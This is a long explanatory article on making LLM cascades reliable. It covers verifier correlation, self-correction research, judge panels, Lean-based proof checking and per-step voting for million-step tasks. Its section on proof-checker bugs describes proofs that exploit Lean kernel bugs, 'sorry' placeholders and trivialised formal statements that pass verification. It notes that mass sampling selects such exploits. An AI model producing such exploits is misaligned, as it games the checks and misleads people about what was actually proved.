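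A developer can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of a set of wrong answers. If each call accepts 30% of them on average, and both calls accept the same 15.3%, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The wrong answers have to come from the cascade's own generator, because the verifier may be much worse at catching that generator's errors than other models' errors.

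The limit is much harder to measure. Han simulated two cases. In the first, a tenth of the wrong answers always passed, and in the second, the same tenth passed 97% of the time. The limit is 0.91 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the data from the two looked almost the same with five verdicts per answer. The difference became clear with 50 verdicts.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. A model fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted 95.4% precision after five checks, against a true value of 95.3%, but the data came from the same kind of distribution that the model assumes. The test shows that the estimation method works, but it does not show how closely real verifiers follow these curves.

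### When further checks do harm

Further checks can also lower precision. Suppose a generator writes 500 right and 500 wrong answers. Each check accepts a right answer with probability 0.9. Every check accepts the same 50 wrong answers, and accepts each of the other 450 with probability 0.2.

| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 140 | 76% |
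| 3 | 365 | 54 | 87% |
| 5 | 295 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 174 | 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 61 | 50 | 55% |

After three checks, almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier never rejects. Each further check removes a tenth of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones. In general, another check helps only if the surviving right answers are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones.

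Adding checks can also lower precision when the verifier has no complete blind spot. In one of Han's synthetic examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but both rates vary from answer to answer. Precision is 69.0% after one check, peaks at 78.7% after five and falls to 62.3% after twenty. The Odds Law predicts 98.2% after five checks and nearly 100% after twenty.

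When checks reject right answers, generating more candidates doesn't seem to solve the problem, because every new candidate goes through the same checks. As with a single verifier, more attempts on a question return more answers, with the same ratio of right to wrong. Han's suggestion that these rejections only cause delay if the program keeps generating candidates therefore seems mistaken. A different kind of check, such as running the code or consulting another source, can help if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first kind accepts.

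### Do models catch their own mistakes?

The easiest check to add is to have the model review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes became less accurate when they tried.

A review can lower accuracy by spoiling right answers. If the model's initial accuracy is p, and a review fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − p)c − pd. At p = 0.8, a review that fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones leaves accuracy unchanged, because it gains and loses four percentage points. At p = 0.95, c has to be more than 19 times d for the review to help, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

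*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct elsewhere. It inserted the same error either into the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or into the user's message. The errors ranged from stating that 1 + 1 is 3 to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the success rate was 64.5% lower on average when the error was in the model's own answer. With that average drop, a model that succeeded 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would succeed about 28% of the time when it was in the model's own answer.

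This figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it is not the share of a model's own mistakes that survive a self-check. A cascade also usually sends an answer to a fresh call, which is closer to putting it in the user's message. In a test more relevant to cascades, Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A verifier only has to reject a wrong answer, which is easier than correcting it, but the low rate suggests that a fresh call to the same model will often miss the same mistake.

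Tsui traced the drop to training data. Typical examples in ordinary instruction data contain no phrases that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while typical examples in two large reasoning datasets contain dozens or more. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the drop by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76.0%.

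Models trained to reason at length showed little or no drop, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that a range of open-weight models, including ones not trained to reason at length, corrected errors inserted into their reasoning. That is a better result than Tsui found for models without such training. The difference may depend on where the error is, since a model that is still reasoning has more chance to notice it than one that has already stated an answer.

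Newer models therefore do much of their self-correction before they give an answer. This raises p, but the errors that remain are probably harder for a separate self-check to find.

### Do panels of judges help?

Using different models as judges should make the checks less correlated. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

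The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If each judge had made the same number of errors, but independently of the others, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

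A panel of nine judges is equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes when the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0.391. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Established ways of combining votes, such as weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

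A program could also require all nine judges to agree, which is a strict series of checks. In these data, the judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, for a precision of 90.9%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The program would return a correct label for only 290 items, a yield of 29%.

Some of the shared errors may not be real errors. Kohli chose a third of the items from those that annotators disagreed on most, and several models could share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. Classifying sentence pairs also differs from checking a solution. But on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the nine judges were again worth only about two votes.

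Iyengar measured repeated judging on actual solutions. Each call went to one of eight LLM judges at random, and the program accepted a solution if most calls did. Adding calls under a majority rule can raise the false-accept rate, which cannot happen when every call must accept. A majority of nine calls accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time if each call has a 30% chance of accepting it, but 95% of the time if each call has a 75% chance.

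| Benchmark | Effect of nine calls on wrong answers accepted | Effect on right answers accepted | Change in final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | up 5.2% | up 2.6% | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| GPQA | down 25% | up 7% | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The percentages in the middle columns are relative to a single call. More calls raise the precision ceiling only if they increase t by a larger factor than f. On MATH-500 they increased f by the larger factor, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved. On the science questions in GPQA, most judges rejected enough of the wrong answers for voting to help, and the gain was largest with 64 candidates. A developer can test whether more calls help by collecting several verdicts on each of a small set of answers known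 to be right or wrong.

### Checking Olympiad proofs five times

Repeated checking by the same model worked very well in Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full proofs, and the program had no access to answers, web search or code. One model played every role:

1. It writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching a final answer and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
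2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. In a separate call, it acts as a verifier and checks every step without trying to repair anything. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks sufficient proof. After a gap, it assumes the claim and continues, so one report can cover the whole proof.
4. Optionally, another call reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
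5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution only if it passes five verification runs out of five. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist.

Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until they had a solution or gave up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. They give this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. They compared this result with scores from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions and pick the best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

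Six problems is a small sample, but MathArena also ran the program with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. The program scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among the 434 human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

These gains are much larger than the work on self-correction would suggest. One reason may be that the verifier's mistakes were less correlated. Huang and Yang report that it seldom missed a critical error, and that running it again usually caught the ones it had missed. If each run has a 30% chance of missing an error, all five miss it about 0.2% of the time, compared with 59% if each has a 90% chance. But they give no error rates for the verifier, so it is unclear how close it came to the 30% case.

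Unlike a plain series of checks, the program also sends a rejected solution back for revision with a list of its faults, so checking can raise p as well as filter solutions. If the verifier objects to a sound step, the model can explain the step more fully instead of discarding the proof.

Part of the gain probably comes from extra thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used all of them on the first draft. The second step gave it another full allowance, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement before any verification. They don't report the total computation or test the program without its five-pass rule, so the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from repeated checking and how much from revision and longer reasoning.

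### Withholding wrong answers and correcting them

A check that cannot revise an answer can only decide whether to return it. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, compared six reliability layers in a program that extracts records from text. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover any accuracy. Deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, did better than paid models.

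This result wouldn't show up in precision alone, because precision rises when a program withholds wrong records. Adding more checks can't raise yield above the share of records that the extraction step gets right.

InfoQ therefore recommends improving extraction before adding checks, and tracking yield as well as accuracy. It also recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible. For example, if a record needs a standard product code, a program can look it up in a table instead of having one model write it and another check it.

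## What changes when the checker is a program or a proof checker?

A cascade can use outside tools as simple as a lookup table. Some tools carry out steps that a language model does badly. A calculator multiplies large numbers, an interpreter runs code, and a search engine finds facts that the model never learned. Other tools, such as test suites, proof checkers and constraint solvers, check results. For example, a constraint solver can check a timetable against a list of rules.

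A tool that carries out a step removes only errors in that step. Suppose a model sets up a word problem correctly 95% of the time and, independently, gets the arithmetic right 80% of the time. It solves 76% of problems on its own and 95% with a calculator. In the other 5%, it gives the calculator the wrong calculation, and repeating it gives the same wrong answer.

A tool that judges results can remove the precision ceiling, if it never accepts a wrong answer. With f = 0, the ceiling from the resampling formula becomes

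tp / (tp + 0 · (1 − p)) = 1

and the chance of success after N attempts is 1 − (1 − tp)^N. This matters most for hard problems. Suppose only one attempt in a thousand is right and the verifier accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about ten wrong answers pass for every right one, and the ceiling is 9%. With an exact checker, 3,000 attempts succeed 95% of the time.

The limits that remain are coverage and the formal statement, which may not say what was meant.

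### One proof in the loop

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a small theorem to introduce it: the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, the definition and the statement can be written as

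```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem isOdd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n)
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k. A proof of the theorem has to supply a number m for which n² = 2m + 1. With an invented first attempt, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a proof that takes n = 2k + 1 and proposes m = 2k² + k. It calls one of Lean's algebra routines to prove the equation.
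2. The routine multiplies out both sides and fails. Lean returns an error with the equation that remains unproved, 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k² + 2k + 1.
3. The program adds the error to the model's input. The right-hand side is short by 2k, so the model changes m to 2k² + 2k.
4. Both sides are now 4k² + 4k + 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

A proof checker's error message shows where the proof went wrong, so a second attempt that uses it has a better chance than a fresh one. The model can use any method to find the proof, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished steps. The proof checker also rejects arguments that a mathematician would readily accept, so t can be low until the model has filled in every detail.

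### From Olympiad problems to open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, combined a language model with Lean in this way. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. According to a timeline on the Lean website, a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by May 2026.

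AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, uses a scoring program in place of a proof checker. Language models propose changes to code, the scoring program runs each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

The time needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the known value of ω. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), DeepMind brought it below 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI brought it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, which compute by adding and multiplying. A program that runs and scores candidate algorithms can confirm that one is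 better than another, but only a proof can establish that no better algorithm exists.

Translating existing proofs into Lean has also become much faster. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that individual mathematicians can now translate the proofs in their own papers into Lean with a subscription to a frontier model.

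### What did Lean certify in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A proof checker can't help with the rest until a model proposes a proof.

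OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that proof checking catches such mistakes, because all three withdrawals came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

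About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a lesser result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were complete.

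A reader can trust each of the remaining 250 or so theorems without following its proof, after checking that the Lean statement matches the paper and that the code compiles. Without Lean code, someone has to read the whole argument. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that required full written proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of the model's proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

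### What did Lean certify in the proofs of VP ≠ VNP?

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP with a Lean version. The problem concerns two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their signs for larger tables too, but the determinant is easy to compute, and nobody had found a fast way to compute the permanent.

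An algebraic circuit is a series of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of n, the number of rows. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's proof, which is at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some positive constant c. Any power n^d equals 2^(d · log n), with logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows d · log n however large d is.

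The Lean version of Anthropic's proof has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean checked every step, so a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can skip nearly all of it. That reader still has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of the permanent, a circuit and the size of a circuit. If the definition of a circuit mistakenly did not allow it to reuse earlier results, for instance, the theorem would be true but weaker than VP ≠ VNP.

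### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Xena gives an example of how easily a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed.

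This particular mistake would do little harm, since no proof of a false statement will pass. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy. Suppose a program translates 100 hard conjectures into Lean and turns ten of them into trivial statements. If the model proves a tenth of the 90 faithful statements and all of the trivial ones, Lean accepts 19 proofs. Ten of those, or 53%, don't prove the intended theorem, even though only 10% of the translations were wrong. That percentage rises as the conjectures get harder, because the model proves fewer of the faithful statements.

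The risk is greater when one system writes both the statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one such system, AxiomProver, from the company Axiom. It translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step without access to what the researcher meant.

Reading the statement can be a large job. Axiom also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalisation is 43.1 million lines long and that they had to work around a problem it uncovered in a published argument. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody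 who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. Buzzard considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable here, because a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, reduces the problem because experts have checked its definitions. It doesn't yet cover everything. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that rushing to formalise the rest would probably do lasting damage.

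Lean also certifies only the proof written in Lean. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) cites researchers who argue that a formalisation doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. A paper can therefore contain a faulty argument for a theorem that its Lean code proves correctly. This is harmless to someone who only needs the theorem, but it will mislead anyone who wants to learn the method.

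### Can a proof checker accept a false proof?

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, including a false one. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, didn't have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Using two checkers with different code protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to fool both.

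Such an exploit is very unlikely to arise by honest mistake. The risk is greater when a program samples many candidates and keeps whatever passes, because this selects exploits as readily as real proofs.

A proof can also take shortcuts that don't depend on a bug in the checker. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof, and everything built on it passes with only a warning. Another command hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust more code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* checked the main files of an earlier OpenAI release for both and found neither. A cascade should run the same check automatically before it accepts a proof.

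Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Should a model only propose?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that cascades should always divide the work as Lean-based ones do. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan by themselves but are useful for generating candidate plans, which a sound (here meaning exact) outside verifier should then accept or reject.

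Their evidence came from puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A checker simulates the plan and reports any move that breaks the rules. About 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on the first attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the checker, the success rate rose to 82%. The group also disguised the puzzle by replacing the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, which leaves its logic unchanged. The checker was just as exact on this version, but even with the same feedback, GPT-4 found a working plan only about 10% of the time.

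The claim that models can't plan now looks much weaker. Later in 2024, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones without a checker. The argument for a sound verifier is less affected, because even at a 97.8% success rate, the user doesn't know which plans are wrong.

Most tasks, such as giving legal advice or writing a good essay, have no sound verifier. The evidence since 2025 is mixed on how much this matters. Huang and Yang's Olympiad program solved five of six problems with a prompted model as its only verifier, so a cascade can gain a lot from an imperfect one. But most models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals, so using them as verifiers for that task would not make a cascade more reliable.

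Exact checking is also spreading beyond mathematics. In the March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose model rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input. Compression suits exact checking because its central requirement, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, is easy to state.

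### Requirements that are hard to formalise

Most software requirements are harder to state precisely. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives an example from a project at Amazon that tracks which groups of servers ("fleets") use which software functions. When one function replaces another, a fleet that uses the old function must also count towards the new one. This holds through any number of replacements, but a fleet counts only once towards a function, even if several chains of replacements lead to it.

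Tests can easily miss part of this. Suppose B and C both replace A, and D replaces both of them. A fleet that uses A should count once towards D. A program that follows each route separately counts the fleet twice, but still passes every test that contains only single chains, such as A to B to D. A formal proof would catch the error if the formal statement included the words "only once". Matsakis expects programmers to leave such statements to the model, and would trust it with this one, which is tedious but not deep.

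Other requirements have no formal version. Matsakis's example is a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. A program can confirm that the warning is present, but prominence is a matter of judgment. Even where a proof is possible, it takes time, and developers won't wait for one if a mistake would do less harm than the delay.

Errors in retrieved evidence cause a similar problem. Suppose a search returns a correct passage for 90% of questions and an outdated one for the rest, and the model always answers from the passage. A program that compares each answer with its passage will approve all of them, including the 10% that are wrong. More checks against the same passages can't raise precision above 90%. Catching the wrong answers requires another source that doesn't contain the same error.

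Matsakis proposes a partial remedy, "trust but verify", for conclusions that no program can check. The agent judges whether the code meets a requirement and writes an evidence file with its reasons and the inputs it used, such as functions and tests. An ordinary program then confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If someone later changes one of those functions, the check fails and the agent has to review its conclusion.

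In Habeas Codicem, a small tool that Matsakis built to try this out, developers can link a function or test to a requirement, and the agent must then include the linked code in its evidence. This prevents the agent from overlooking the most relevant code, but not from reasoning badly about it. Matsakis relies on other agents to reread the recorded reasons later and find what the first agent missed. These reviews are imperfect verifiers, with the correlated errors usual in repeated checks by similar models. The exact part of the check guarantees only that the reviews start from accurate and up-to-date inputs.

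## How can a long task be finished without a fatal error?

When a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that usually gets each step right will still fail most of the time. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing a hundred steps without error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a thousand steps, it is about 0.004%. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps, the error rate per step can be no higher than about one in 20 million.

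In practice, errors also lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined long runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific work, and found that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. This makes a late error harder to trace and is a good reason to catch each error before the next step builds on it. It doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how likely each step is to go wrong when all the earlier steps were right.

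### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a program called MAKER that corrects errors at every step:

- Each call carries out one step. The model sees only what it needs for that step, not the history of the run.
- The program samples answers to the step until one has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, for example, the votes A, A, B, A, A settle the step.
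- The program discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, and samples again.

Suppose a step has two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) · (1 − p)^j. Switching every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) · p^j. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the switched one, whatever j is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and

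step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Having only two possible answers is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to win. The table applies the formula to p = 0.99 and a task of 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) steps.

| Lead required (k) | Odds that a step is right | Chance that every step is right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
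| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion to 1 | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Raising k by one multiplies the odds by 99, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same overall risk. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For s steps and a tolerated chance of failure d, it is about

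k = ln(s/d) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. With d = 5% and p = 0.99, a million steps require k = 4, a hundred million require 5 and a trillion require 7. The accuracy of a single vote matters more. At p = 0.9, a million steps require k = 8, and at p = 0.6 they require k = 42 and about 210 votes per step. If p is below one half and the wrong votes agree, more voting only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

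### Why short steps are cheaper

Voting becomes expensive when each call carries out many steps. Suppose a call does m steps, and two calls agree only if they match on all of them. If each step is correct with probability p, the whole call is correct with probability p^m. Errors can occur at any step, so most wrong sequences differ from each other and their votes don't help decide the result. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, grouping m steps into each call multiplies the cost of the whole task by about 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, the factor is 1.1 for ten steps per call, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand.

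The cost model assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, but the language model also has to read a prompt on every call. With a long prompt and p = 0.99, ten steps per call (m = 10) could be cheaper than one, provided the language model stays equally accurate in a longer reply. The exponential cost becomes a serious problem only when m approaches 1/(1 − p), the average number of steps before an error.

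### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* had used the puzzle to test reasoning models of the time, which usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

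MAKER's version had 20 disks. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. If the smallest disk was not the one just moved, the model should move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned its move and the new position, and two votes matched only if both the move and the position were identical.

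The team first estimated the accuracy and cost of several models on a sample of steps. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the team expected the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, to finish the task for much less money. They calculated that k = 3 would give gpt-4.1-mini at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula above, this requires a p of at least 99.64%. The team ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step was wrong in both runs, which suggested that its errors were close to independent.

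The program then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used nearly all its calls on the first three votes on each step, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that. Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies misread the list of disks on one peg, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 instead. These replies recorded the new position in two different ways, so their votes counted as two separate answers. If the program had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together and the result would have been closer.

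### Did discarding replies help?

Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It found three legal moves when, according to its instructions, there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

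Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average accuracy, but it helped reduce repeated errors on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and all steps equally hard, there should have been at most one or two such steps in the whole run. The count was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the program discarded both. Repeated errors matter more than the average accuracy because one wrong move is enough to ruin the run.

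### Is Towers of Hanoi a fair test?

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle exactly, as Brooker (2025) pointed out in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* during the debate over Apple's paper, before MAKER appeared. Brooker had asked Kiro, an AI coding tool, to build a Towers of Hanoi game. He argued that the more important question is whether systems built with language models can play such games, and that they clearly can. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a program can carry out a very large number of model steps without an error, not to solve the puzzle. The puzzle suits this test because its length is adjustable and the right answer to every step is known.

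Another objection is that the prompt supplied the strategy. The team did this deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and reports that models most often suggest this strategy when they must choose one themselves. A further objection is that few real tasks forbid every error. The team replies that some safety-critical systems do, and that a strict test reveals kinds of error that a lenient one would miss.

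The team also split the task into steps by hand. For most work, finding a good way to split the task is much of the problem, and Meyerson and colleagues leave it as an open question. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini split the problems itself. One call splits a problem into two simpler ones and specifies how to combine their answers, other calls vote on the proposed splits, and the program repeats this on each part. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A calculator is more accurate, but the program was not designed specifically for multiplication.

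A more serious limit is that the steps of Towers of Hanoi are all about equally easy. If a single step in a task has p = 0.4 and the wrong votes agree, a vote with k = 4 gets that step right only 16% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 16% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) reports this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few steps are much harder than the rest and voting on single steps was not enough. Its method also has the model work some way ahead and combines evidence from several steps, which got OpenAI's o4-mini past a puzzle size at which it had otherwise failed.

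### When is it safe to build on an intermediate result?

Many tasks have no exact answers to vote on, but a verifier can still check each step. Keeping the steps it accepts saves a lot of work. Suppose a task has two parts, and a model solves each half the time. If the model attempts the whole task four times, it gets both parts right in at least one attempt 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). If it attempts each part four times, it solves both 88% of the time ((1 − 0.5⁴)²), because the two right answers no longer have to come from the same attempt.

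The danger is that a wrong step passes the check and spoils everything after it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a program that keeps the first accepted candidate for each step and gives up on the task if it rejects R candidates in a row. Let ρ be the chance that the verifier rejects a candidate, and α the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. The chance that N steps all end correctly is then at least

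[(1 − ρ^R) · (1 − α)]^N

More retries bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't change α, for the same reason that resampling a single answer can't raise its precision. For a 95% chance of success over N steps, α has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/N). For 100 steps, that is about one wrong step in every 2,000 accepted.

An ordinary verifier falls well short of this. With p = 0.9, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 at every step, α is 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. With plenty of retries, the program finishes 100 steps correctly about 29% of the time, compared with 0.003% for an unchecked run. Reaching 95% would require lowering f to about 0.4%. MAKER solves the same problem by voting, since raising k lowers the share of wrong steps it accepts.

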